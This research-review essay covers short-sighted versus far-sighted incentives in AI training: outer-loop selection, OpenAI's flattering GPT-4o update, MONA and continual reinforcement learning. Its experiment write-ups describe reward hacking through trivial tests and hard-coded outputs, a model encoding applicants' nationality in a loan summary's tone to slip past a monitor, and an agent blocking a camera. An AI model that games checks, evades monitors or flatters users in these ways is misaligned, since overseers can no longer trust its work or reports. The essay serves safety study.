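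Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one invented memory of a defection that had gone badly and set its previous action to cooperation. Without a favourable start like this, the agent always learned to defect, and even with it, only 10 of 30 runs became cooperative. Cooperation persisted in much longer runs of 50,000 steps. The experiment shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee a myopic agent, but it doesn't show that such failures are common.

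### A news recommender that changes its readers

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, more often from a loyal type. A small neural network predicts which type of article the reader will click on and puts an article of that type at the top of the page. Readers of that reader's type then become more or less loyal, depending on how much the top article interests them, and their interest in its topic grows. The network learns only from the current click.

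In some populations of 20 networks, each network learned separately. In others, population-based training replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. Over 20 trials, copying raised accuracy faster. It also made the mix of readers and their interests change faster, and increased the total change in interests. In most runs, the site had only one type of reader after a few hundred steps.

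Faster learning alone could make networks change their readers faster, so the researchers also compared networks at equal accuracy. The populations with copying had caused larger shifts than those without it above 60% accuracy, but smaller shifts below that level. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive that copying reveals.

The researchers built the simulation so that any recommender would change its readers, so copying increased the shifts but didn't create them. The results also held only if the reader types started out about equally common and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests did. The simulation therefore shows that an outer loop can make an existing drift worse, but not whether this happens on any real news site.

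### Swapping environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner to arrive. The outer loop ranks learners against one another, so cooperating helps a competitor. If there are more learners than steps between rankings, no learner returns to an environment it has influenced until after the next ranking.

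In the game and the prediction task, context swapping reduced the behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except in a population of 10 with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped every Q-learning agent from becoming mostly cooperative.

Moving networks between copies of the environment failed in the news simulation. With population-based training, it made no clear difference to the shifts. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. Each network had changed its own readers, so a network that moved to another copy met readers with different interests. The method needs environments that stay interchangeable and don't influence one another. This would be a problem for an assistant that works with the same person for months, because what it learns about that person is of little use with the next one.

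### OpenAI's choice of a flattering ChatGPT

Companies run an outer loop when they test several versions of a model on users and release the one that does best. The measures vary. Cursor's tests of Composer, for example, counted surviving edits and complaints. The clearest public account of a company using return visits to choose between versions concerns an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

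The flattery seems to have come from ordinary training on users' immediate reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People who worked on the model told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI also updated it using millions of users' choices between two answers, as Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* reports.

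The company then had to choose which version to release. OpenAI describes small A/B tests that compare ratings, preferences between answers and "usage patterns", which it doesn't define. According to a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), engineers made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at the company. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter and to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released it.

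These accounts support some conclusions much better than others:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded replies that users liked | OpenAI's own account |
| Good test results outweighed the doubts of expert testers | OpenAI's account and the New York Times |
| Users came back to HH more often | Four employees, through the New York Times |
| Return visits decided the choice | An inference, since users also preferred HH's answers |
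| Flattery caused the extra visits | An inference, since the update also changed memory and other features |
| Choosing between versions made ChatGPT flattering | Doubtful, since OpenAI traced the flattery to training |

The episode also differs from the game that Krueger and colleagues studied. To resemble a cooperating agent in that game, HH would have had to give up some approval in one conversation to do better in a later one, and none of the accounts describes this. HH did well on both measures, so training on immediate approval could have produced it without any hidden incentive to change users.

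A bias towards returning users could still have built up over several releases. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too flattering. Mint reports that people inside the company credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. But training on users' preferences would have had the same effect, and OpenAI has not published the comparisons between versions needed to separate the two causes.

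Return visits remained important to OpenAI after the failure. The company told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. In October 2025, a memo to employees set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. But OpenAI also made changes that went against this measure. It replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which it says reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, and later retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites outside studies that found newer models safer in this respect.

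OpenAI said in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. If that measure becomes part of the training reward, the incentive to influence users' later reactions will no longer be hidden from the model.

### How much selection a few A/B tests can provide

Choosing between a handful of versions shapes a model's behaviour much less than training does. A gradient update can adjust billions of parameters and make particular replies more likely, and a developer can make thousands of such updates. An A/B test gives a few numbers for each version, and the developer can choose only among versions that already exist.

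Suppose a company tests five model versions, and the share of users who return the next day has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across versions. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing it would raise the return rate by about 0.23 points, or less if the test is noisy. Only part of that gain would come from any tendency to influence users' future behaviour, because speed and accuracy also bring people back.

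OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If it had picked each from five candidates, it would have chosen one of 3,125 possible sequences, which is equivalent to fewer than 12 yes-or-no decisions. *Non-myopia stories* suggests treating engineers' adjustments to training as a weak outer loop of this kind, but leaves open whether they involve enough selection to make a model non-myopic.

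Population-based training also copies the winner's parameters, so the next round starts from them. OpenAI describes training each update anew from a pretrained base model. If it always did this, the winning version would pass on its training recipe, but not necessarily every habit that helped it win. Engineers can restore some of those habits by working out why a version won and deliberately training the next one to do the same. This deliberate training could have a much larger effect than the test itself, and the incentive would then reach the model through its ordinary reward.

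Selection has more influence where the training reward is neutral. In the game, the inner learner's updates discourage cooperation because cooperating reduces the immediate reward by 1/2. Without that reduction, even a weak outer loop could decide the outcome. Suppose two versions of a storytelling chatbot get equally good ratings, but one tends to stop at a cliffhanger. Training on the ratings would favour neither version, but an A/B test that counts return visits would favour the one with cliffhangers.

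This assumes each user stays with one version throughout the test. A company could imitate context swapping by picking a version at random for each conversation. If it scored versions only on what happened within their own conversations, the cliffhanger would help whichever version the user got next. The incentive would come back if the company recorded which version the user had talked to before each return visit.

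### Tests on language models

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a proposal by one of the researchers behind the 2020 experiments, suggests giving the same game to language models. A consequence-blind system is one that doesn't act on incentives to influence its environment. The original test was designed for learning algorithms, not finished models, so the difficulty is how to tell a language model its goal. A prompt could state the goal, but the result might depend heavily on the wording. The preferred method is to fine-tune the model in the game with γ set to 0 and see whether it still cooperates. The proposal includes no results.

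Its author would treat continued cooperation after this training as fairly strong evidence that a model is dangerous, which seems like too strong a conclusion. The Q-learning agents cooperated because of misleading averages, and a language model might cooperate because it has read many stories about people who do. A commenter similarly objects that the model could be simulating a person who plans ahead. The author suggests testing models on material far from their training data, such as an invented language. A capable model might also recognize the test, because the 2020 paper is probably in its training data.

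In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect and also became more selfish in other tasks, such as dividing money. This suggests that habits learned in a simple game can spread to other tasks, so it is risky to deploy a model fine-tuned on such a game. But the opponent was not the model's own past self, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model would give up immediate reward to get more later.

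In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) studied models whose outputs change the world and thereby affect their later outputs. They found that a model can pursue an objective through such a loop while causing harmful side effects. This happens while the model is in use, so it requires no copying or further training.

Some tests of myopia in language models cover a much shorter span. The discussion of *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models* is about whether a model accepts a less likely next word in order to do better on later words in the same answer. One commenter distinguishes this from giving something up now to benefit in a later episode, which is what the 2020 game tests. A model could plan a whole paragraph without having any motivation to affect the next conversation.

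A closer test of A/B selection would need several copies of a language model and simulated users who remember earlier conversations. Researchers could train every copy on ratings of single conversations, overwrite the worst-rated copies with the best-rated ones after every ten conversations, and compare the results with a population trained without overwriting. If the models in the first population began to accept lower ratings early on in exchange for higher ones later, researchers could then swap users between copies to see whether this behavior stopped.

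## Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval: MONA

A developer can stop an agent from working towards late rewards by leaving them out of training, but the agent still has to learn to prepare for later steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose that an overseer supply this foresight by judging in advance how useful each action will be. During training, their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), scores each action by its immediate reward plus the overseer's judgement and gives it no credit for later rewards.

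The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, want to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. MONA targets only what they call multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two steps that increase the reward only in combination, such as switching off an alarm and later doing something that would have set it off.

### The rule for a single step

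Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* that maximizes the reward now plus the expected rewards from all later steps:

$$r(s_i, a) + E\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right]$$

MONA replaces the sum with the overseer's approval:

$$r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In effect, MONA treats every step as the end of the task and uses the overseer's estimate where a bootstrapped update would use a value function.

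Suppose a coding agent can start a long task in three ways, none of which earns anything immediately, and γ is 1:

| First step | Reward recorded later | Overseer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional design with thorough tests | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Tests that check almost nothing | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Unfamiliar design that works very well | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the empty tests because the agent's later code will pass them, while MONA favours the conventional design. The overseer doesn't have to recognize the empty tests as an exploit, as long as it sees less reason to approve of them than of the conventional design. But it also sees little reason to approve of the unfamiliar design, so MONA doesn't favour that design, even though it is the best honest option.

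Farquhar and colleagues analyse the incentives with a diagram of causes and effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that training uses to score the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state to every later reward. Under MONA, they stop at the current step's reward and approval. The agent therefore gains nothing from keeping its access for later steps, unless the overseer approves of that. It can still gain by influencing the approval, for example by making a poor plan sound convincing.

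In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that rewarding outcomes over long periods strengthens the incentive to pursue convergent instrumental subgoals, which are useful for almost any goal. They expect exploits within a single step to be less dangerous, and more likely to make the agent useless than harmful.

### Writing tests, then code

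In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions didn't mention test coverage. The reward for the code was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed. Gemini was already good at such problems, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

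Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. David Lindner, one of the researchers, described this pattern in a 2025 interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP. The tests might cover only a special case, such as an empty list for which the right answer is zero, and the code would always return zero. This earned a high reward but did badly on tests the researchers had held back. Models trained with MONA earned less of the training reward but did better on the held-back tests. The paper plots these results, with ten runs for each method.

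Both methods used the same ratings, so the difference came from whether the first step was also trained on the second step's reward. The ratings of the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Suppose trivial tests lower the rating from 1.0 to 0.8 but raise the share of tests passed from 0.6 to 1.0. Choosing trivial tests then changes the reward credited to the first step by −0.02 + 0.40 = +0.38 under ordinary training, and by −0.02 under MONA.

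Filan asked what would happen if trivial tests were rated as highly as comprehensive ones. Lindner replied that the model would then keep its initial habits, because nothing would push it either way. He thinks the rater slightly favoured more comprehensive tests despite its instructions, and that a human overseer would do the same. The researchers didn't test a rater that ignored coverage completely. MONA therefore depends on the first step of an exploit looking at least slightly worse than honest work.

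Some models also hard-coded the expected output for each test input. This exploit needs only the second step, so MONA doesn't prevent it. The researchers discouraged it with a penalty of 0.002 per character of code, so 500 extra characters cancel the reward for passing every test.

### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

In the second experiment, Gemini summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

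| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Score on loan decisions | Nearly perfect | About 70% |
| Monitor's penalty, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Effect of changing only the stated nationality | Score falls sharply | Almost none |

A nearly perfect score requires information about nationality, so the model trained in the ordinary way must have passed that information through the summary. One example suggests that it did so through a favourable or critical tone. A Welsh applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which the model summarized as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the model warned that the same finances left "very little disposable income".

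The monitor apparently didn't cause this concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed. They suspect the model already avoided the subject before this training.

Part of the exploit didn't require coordination between the summarizing and deciding steps. When the researchers kept the decision-making model fixed, they found that ordinary training first produced a hint that even this model would pick up. Training later produced a better code, which worked only because the two steps had learned together.

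### Blocking the camera

The third experiment takes place on a small grid, where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. An intended solution that takes 10 moves would earn 0.90, while an exploit that takes 25 moves would earn 1.75.

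To calculate approval, the researchers first trained an expert that pushes in only one box. They then scored each of the agent's moves by the expected reward if this expert took over from there. Blocking the camera doesn't help the expert push in its one box, so the move earns no extra approval, even though the experiment still rewards a second box.

The main version calculates the best policy exactly instead of training a neural network. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box. A further version trained a small network with PPO, and Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data that the researchers released:

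| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| PPO with MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath also reran the exact calculation. The PPO figures, however, come from the original runs, so they don't independently confirm the result.

### Horizons between one step and the whole task

A developer can compromise by adding up the real rewards for the next *M* steps and using approval for everything after that. Unlike a discount factor, which reduces later rewards gradually, this method gives full weight to real rewards within those *M* steps and none to later ones.

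In the grid, lengthening the horizon eventually brought back the exploit, once the agent could look far enough ahead to count the reward from blocking the camera. Very short horizons also caused problems when Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the expert's approval scores, because the agent needed to look several steps ahead to make up for the errors. Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still gave good behaviour with noisy approval. The noise raised the shortest useful horizon but barely changed the horizon at which the exploit appeared.

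Lindner acknowledged that random noise is a mild test. A human overseer is more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly, and an agent could learn to exploit that. He considers it an open question whether such biases would lead the overseer to reward the first steps of an exploit.

Nor does a longer horizon always produce a more capable agent. In a counterexample from the paper, an agent chooses between two paths whose total rewards are 91 and −91. Lindner's version has these steps:

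| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 |

An agent that counts only one reward takes the upper path, which happens to be the best one. An agent that counts two prefers the lower path, by 9 to −9, and one that counts all three prefers the upper path again. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could stumble into an exploit because its first move happens to look good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that MONA prevents every multi-step exploit, although they think finding one by accident is much less dangerous than training that searches for them.

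When the horizon is longer than one step, some rewards beyond it also affect the agent's choices indirectly. With a horizon of five steps, the agent's choice at step 1 depends on what it will do at step 5, which training shapes with rewards up to step 9. The researchers say the combined effect is hard to predict but probably milder than that of optimizing the whole task.

### What the overseer fails to recognize

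MONA prevents the agent from learning through trial and error that an apparently bad move works, so it can't discover that an odd-looking safeguard prevents failures. Similarly, if nobody reviewing patches knows that a certain shortcut fails after three weeks, the agent can take it every day without ever receiving a lower score.

Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to learn a move like the 37th that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts this is the best example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He thinks some opening moves that programs discovered later make the point better, though even these often make sense after looking ten moves ahead.

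An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer, because judging a move is often easier than finding it. Lindner compared this with recognizing a student's research proposal as excellent even though he couldn't have thought of it himself. The paper also includes a proof for the case where approval equals the reward an expert would expect to earn after taking over from the agent. In that case, MONA produces a policy that earns at least as much as the expert's, since at each step it can pick a better action than the expert would. The proof assumes exact scores and perfect optimization.

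How much MONA would reduce performance on realistic tasks is unknown. Lindner said he most wanted follow-up work to include more realistic experiments, and that training language models over many steps had been too difficult when the project began. Filan suggested training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur.

The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. When a reader asked in the blog post's comments why companies weren't already using the method if it worked, Farquhar and colleagues answered that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, while MONA often lowers the reward developers measure. Another exchange was about whether an agent that operates a computer might learn to please its judges without getting anything done. The researchers replied that an overseer might wrongly approve a click on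 a restaurant's menu link, but would then approve going back and clicking the booking link. They also recommended showing the overseer the screen that appears immediately after each click, to prevent simple mistakes.

The length of a step also matters, because an agent can carry out a long exploit within a single step that lasts a whole day. Lindner advises using the longest step in which the model couldn't do catastrophic or irreversible damage. For example, someone might judge a research agent's approach after an hour of work rather than wait a day to judge its result.

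MONA also concerns only what training rewards. A model that acquired a longer-term goal elsewhere, such as in pretraining, could still choose a single action now that commits its later steps to that goal. A developer could also bring back selection on delayed outcomes by training several versions with MONA and releasing the one whose users stay longest, as with the outer loops that undo myopic training.

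### How outcomes get into the approval

The incentive analysis assumes that approval doesn't depend on what the action actually causes. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce it, roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | How an exploit could earn it |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself | Only if the action would help the overseer's own plan |
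| Overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Only if the overseer sees why it would help |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Forecasters foresee the high reward, and the overseer doesn't see how it comes about |
| Overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The action nudges the overseer into completing the exploit |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any exploit that works in the simulator |
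| The agent finishes the task in reality | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They tested something close to the fourth method on the loans. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and they used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with a later version of itself, but it learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. The decisions again depended on nationality, although the training was still myopic.

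The researchers' advice on prediction markets became more cautious. Their blog post lists a market among acceptable sources of approval. A reader objected that traders might correctly predict that a strategy will succeed without anyone understanding it, and the researchers agreed that one could no longer say individual people understood the strategy in that case. In the later interview, Lindner gave markets as an example of how future reward can leak into approval.

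According to Filan, the danger arises when the overseer foresees an exploit's high reward but not the trick behind it. Someone might, for example, approve a new company structure because it will plainly raise profits, without seeing that the profits will come from fraud. The overseer won't approve the exploit's first move if it doesn't foresee the reward, or if it foresees both the reward and the trick.

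This also explains why Farquhar and colleagues are wary of hindsight feedback for more capable future models. Hindsight helped the shopping assistant in *RLHS* because the customer learned whether the TV supported 8K. But if an agent can influence the outcome or how people see it, showing the outcome to the overseer also rewards that influence.

### Heath's learned overseers

A developer would probably train a model to give the approval, since no human can judge millions of steps. Heath tried this in the camera experiment, training two simple classifiers on recorded runs to estimate, for each move, the probability that the run would end as intended and the probability that it would end in the exploit. The approval was the first probability minus the second. A move with estimates of 0.6 and 0.1 would get an approval of 0.5, and one with 0.3 and 0.6 would get −0.3.

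The best agent trained this way never used the exploit, but it pushed in one box in only 11.9% of runs. Since it did neither in the other 88% or so, the absence of the exploit is weak evidence of safety. Heath makes the same point, noting that the approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything coherent.

This agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, or about 31 episodes of the maximum length, compared with roughly a million steps in the original experiment. Most of Heath's settings had only one run, and the network and training setup differed from the original. The gap between 11.9% and 99.9% therefore can't be attributed to the learned approval alone. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, the exploit, or both.

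More basically, the experiment can't settle whether outcome-trained approval is safe, because Heath's second classifier learned from runs already labelled as exploits, while MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognize exploits. Without those labels, a developer would have only the recorded rewards, which would be highest in runs where the camera was blocked. A classifier trained on those rewards would learn to approve of blocking the camera.

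### Learning what works without rewarding the result

Farquhar and colleagues' rule excludes approval based on the consequences of the agent's own action, but it lets an overseer learn from experience. Before knowing how today's patch will do, a reviewer who has seen many patches fail can approve of staged rollouts, which release a change to a few users first. How today's patch turns out doesn't affect the agent's reward for writing it.

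Training the overseer on misleading records can remove this protection. Suppose 10% of ordinary patches have a recorded failure, but only 2% of patches that switch off an error alert do, because most of their failures go unnoticed. An overseer trained to predict recorded success would score ordinary patches 0.90 and those that switch off the alert 0.98. An agent trained with MONA would then get a higher reward for switching off the alert, and get it immediately, so a two-step exploit would become a one-step exploit.

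How far this can go depends on whose patches the overseer learns from and when:

| How the overseer learns | What can reach the agent's reward |
|---|---|
| Trained once on other people's patches, then frozen | Misleading patterns already in the old records |
| Retrained every month on the agent's patches | Exploits the agent has since discovered |
| Scores each patch after seeing its result | The result of that patch |

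The least obvious problem is monthly retraining of the overseer, which can let delayed rewards reach the agent through the overseer's approval. Each update still looks myopic, because each patch is scored before anyone knows its result. But if the agent occasionally switches off an alert, the apparent success enters the records, and next month's overseer approves of doing it again. If the overseer learns to predict all of the agent's later reward, it becomes a value function, and MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with bootstrapping.

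Freezing the overseer prevents this loop, but its judgement becomes outdated as the software changes. Engineers could instead study the new results and change what the overseer approves of only when they understand why something works. They would find a good reason for staged rollouts, and would probably investigate why patches without alerts seemed so reliable. The agent would still miss any useful lesson that the engineers couldn't explain.

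## Learning without episodes: continual reinforcement learning in deployment

MONA keeps agents from learning useful lessons that no overseer can foresee or explain. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that agents should learn those lessons from the results of their own actions, and should keep learning for as long as they operate. Researchers call this continual reinforcement learning. Developers never freeze and release a final version of the agent, and its experience is often not divided into episodes that each start afresh. An agent can keep learning indefinitely from rewards that each cover only a few seconds, so continual learning does not necessarily mean a long training horizon.

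### The case for never stopping

Silver led the development of AlphaGo, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that developers are running out of good human data, and that an agent trained on experts' advance judgements can't discover strategies the experts undervalue. They want rewards to come from measured results instead. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep over many months, and a language tutor from exam results. A user's report that a cake tasted good would also count, because the user gives it after eating the cake.

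Silver and Sutton intend such agents to take steps that do harm in the short term if those steps contribute to long-term success.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, make a more practical case. Developers usually train an agent, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance has dropped too far. Behdin and colleagues think this wastes information whenever a deployed agent still receives a trustworthy reward and is too limited to have found the best policy. They give four reasons why such an agent's situation keeps changing:

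- its own actions change the world, as when a recommender changes users' tastes
- the world changes anyway, through seasons, wear or new regulations
- people change what they want from the agent
- situations arise that never occurred in training

A draughts program that has solved the game can stop learning. Whether other agents can stop depends partly on their size. Kumar and colleagues describe a program that predicts electricity prices in a world with only two seasons, each with a fixed price pattern. A large neural network can learn both patterns and then stop, but a small one has room for only one, so it has to relearn the pattern every time the season changes.

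### What replaces the episode

Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can return to situations it has been in before, most simply by starting a new episode. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents can't do this in the real world. For example, a coding agent that has deleted a customer's records can't return to the time before the deletion and try again.

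They propose describing the environment as a history process, in which the next observation can depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment never resets, and training is not separate from testing, because the agent trains on all its past experience and is tested on everything that comes next.

This makes it harder to say how well an agent is doing. Bowling and Elelimy suggest comparing it with alternative policies, starting from each situation the agent actually reached:

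$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(G_t^{\text{alternative}} - G_t^{\text{agent}}\right)$$

Each *G* is the expected discounted reward over the next *H* steps. An agent adapts well if its regret approaches zero for every alternative in a chosen set. Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that the measure can't rank two agents, because the agents will have reached different situations.

It also has a limited horizon. Suppose a coding agent can take a shortcut every day that earns 1 extra unit of reward immediately but loses 5 units thirty days later. If each step is a day and *H* is 20, each comparison counts the gains from new shortcuts but not the later losses, so an agent that always takes the shortcut has no regret. Bowling and Elelimy note that *H* could specify how far ahead an agent should consider its effects, but someone would still have to choose *H*.

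The same is true of training. Carlsmith's incentivized episode can't extend past the end of the training run, and learning that never ends removes this limit. But a later result still doesn't reinforce an action unless some update credits the action for it.

### Average reward

Kumar and colleagues prefer an objective with no horizon, the average reward per step over an unlimited future:

$$\bar{r} = \liminf_{T \to \infty} E\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\right]$$

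The objective is the value that the agent's expected average reward per step over its first *T* steps approaches as *T* grows. If this average keeps oscillating, the lim inf is the lowest level to which it keeps returning. The agent should make this long-run average as high as it can with the computation available at each step.

Suppose an agent can pay 1,000 once to raise its reward by 0.01 at every later step. Over *T* steps, the payment changes the average by 0.01 − 1,000/*T*:

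| Steps counted | Change in average reward |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | +0.009 |
| Unlimited | +0.01 |

An agent that maximizes average reward should accept a one-time loss of 1,000 in exchange for a permanent gain of 0.01 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gain is worth only 0.01/(1 − 0.99), or about 1, so the agent should refuse. To accept, it would need a discount factor above roughly 0.99999, which means an effective horizon of about 100,000 steps, or 274 years if each step lasts a day.

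Under average reward, the payment would be worth making even if it cost a billion, because any one-time loss averages out to zero over unlimited time. The same is true of temporary failures. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, an agent that performs very badly for its first 10,000 steps gets the same average as an otherwise identical agent without the bad start. A second criterion can break such ties by ranking higher the policy that does better at every discount factor close enough to 1. Kumar and colleagues suspect that continual learning seldom needs this criterion, because an agent that learns slowly will fall behind again after every change in its environment, which lowers its average.

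Behdin and colleagues raise a more serious problem. Average reward is useful only if the agent can recover from its mistakes, and real systems can shut down or lose users for good. If one assistant loses its only customer after a day and another after ten years, and neither earns anything afterwards, both have an average reward of 0.

### Why real learners look less far ahead

An agent also has to find out that the payment of 1,000 is worthwhile. Suppose its reward varies randomly from step to step with a standard deviation of 1. To measure a gain of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.005, it would need about 80,000 steps before the payment and 80,000 after it. In a simulator, it could go back and make the payment repeatedly, as Qwen replayed the same weeks four times in SMB Bench. In the real world it can try only once, and by the time it has enough data, other changes may have altered its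 reward by more than 0.01.

Assigning credit is also difficult. A continual learner can keep a credit trace, a fading record of recent actions that determines how much credit each one gets for a new reward. If the trace fades by 1% per step, an action gets 37% as much credit for a reward 100 steps later as for an immediate one, and only 0.004% as much after 1,000 steps. Behdin and colleagues suggest that when a reward comes too late for the trace, the agent may still learn from differences in value between the situations it meets. A value function can supply these differences, but its estimates become outdated as the environment changes.

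Neural networks also tend to lose old knowledge as they learn new tasks, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Long training can make them worse at learning anything new. Kumar and colleagues don't think forgetting is always harmful. A software engineer who has forgotten a programming language can relearn it when a year-long project requires it. An agent with limited capacity does best by keeping what will be useful fairly soon and dropping what will be useful only in the distant future. Its behaviour may therefore be fairly short-sighted even though its objective has no horizon.

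These are still largely unsolved problems. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton himself considers most existing algorithms incapable of continual learning.

### Changing the weights or writing a note

Language-model agents can store what they learn in updated weights or in written notes. A note changes only what the model reads next time, so deleting it restores the original model. Some coding agents already use notes. For example, several copies of Anthropic's Claude Code can share a text file, CLAUDE.md, while they work on the same task.

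A note can direct an agent towards a distant event without any training. If the note records that a client will decide in March whether to renew its contract, the agent may start working towards a renewal in January, even though no reward has depended on that decision. Training affects what the agent writes in its notes only if the developer rewards later work and gives the notes some of the credit, as Cursor does with the summaries Composer writes during long tasks.

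Continual weight updates are much less common in language models. Most providers train on fixed datasets and release a new model every few months, as Behdin and colleagues noted in June 2026. The main exception they give is Cursor's Tab. They also describe an algorithm, not a language model, that the ride service Lyft began using in 2021 and that keeps learning while it matches drivers with passengers. Looking ahead is more useful for this algorithm than for Tab, because each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible later.

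| System | What changes | What the learning takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Tab | Model weights, every few hours | Whether the user accepts one suggestion |
| Cursor's Composer | Model weights, about every five hours | Users' reactions, within an hour when Cursor described it |
| Lyft's matching | Estimates of value, continually | This match and its effect on later ones |
| Agents with a shared notes file | Text | Whatever the agents write down |

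Tab is the clearest example that continual learning need not extend an agent's horizon. Training keeps updating its weights, but each reward still covers a single suggestion.

Lyft reported shorter waits for passengers and more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Before using the algorithm everywhere, the company tested it by alternating between matching policies in live operation. Its engineers wrote that an algorithm that can update itself is difficult to trust. Behdin and colleagues would go further and let agents decide when and how to update, whereas Cursor still tests each new version of Composer before releasing it.

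### The safety benefits that Silver and Sutton expect

Silver and Sutton accept that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent pursues distant goals on its own for long periods. They also think continual learning could make agents safer.

An agent that keeps learning can adapt when equipment breaks or society changes. It can also notice that its behaviour distresses people, and stop. However, a health assistant whose reward falls with every complaint could raise that reward either by giving better advice or by getting better at talking users out of complaining.

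Developers could also correct a badly chosen reward while the agent is in use. In the scheme Silver and Sutton sketch, a neural network combines measurements such as heart rate and sleep into a reward, and feedback on users' satisfaction gradually adjusts the network. If an agent started making far too many paperclips, people would object and the reward would change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. This should work for faults that people notice early, but if the damage takes a year to appear, the agent will have earned reward for causing it all that time. Silver and Sutton don't claim that the method guarantees good goals.

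Finally, they expect the physical world to slow AI self-improvement, because real-world tests such as drug trials take a long time. This limit is much weaker in software, where feedback can arrive within an hour, and in any field that has a good simulator.

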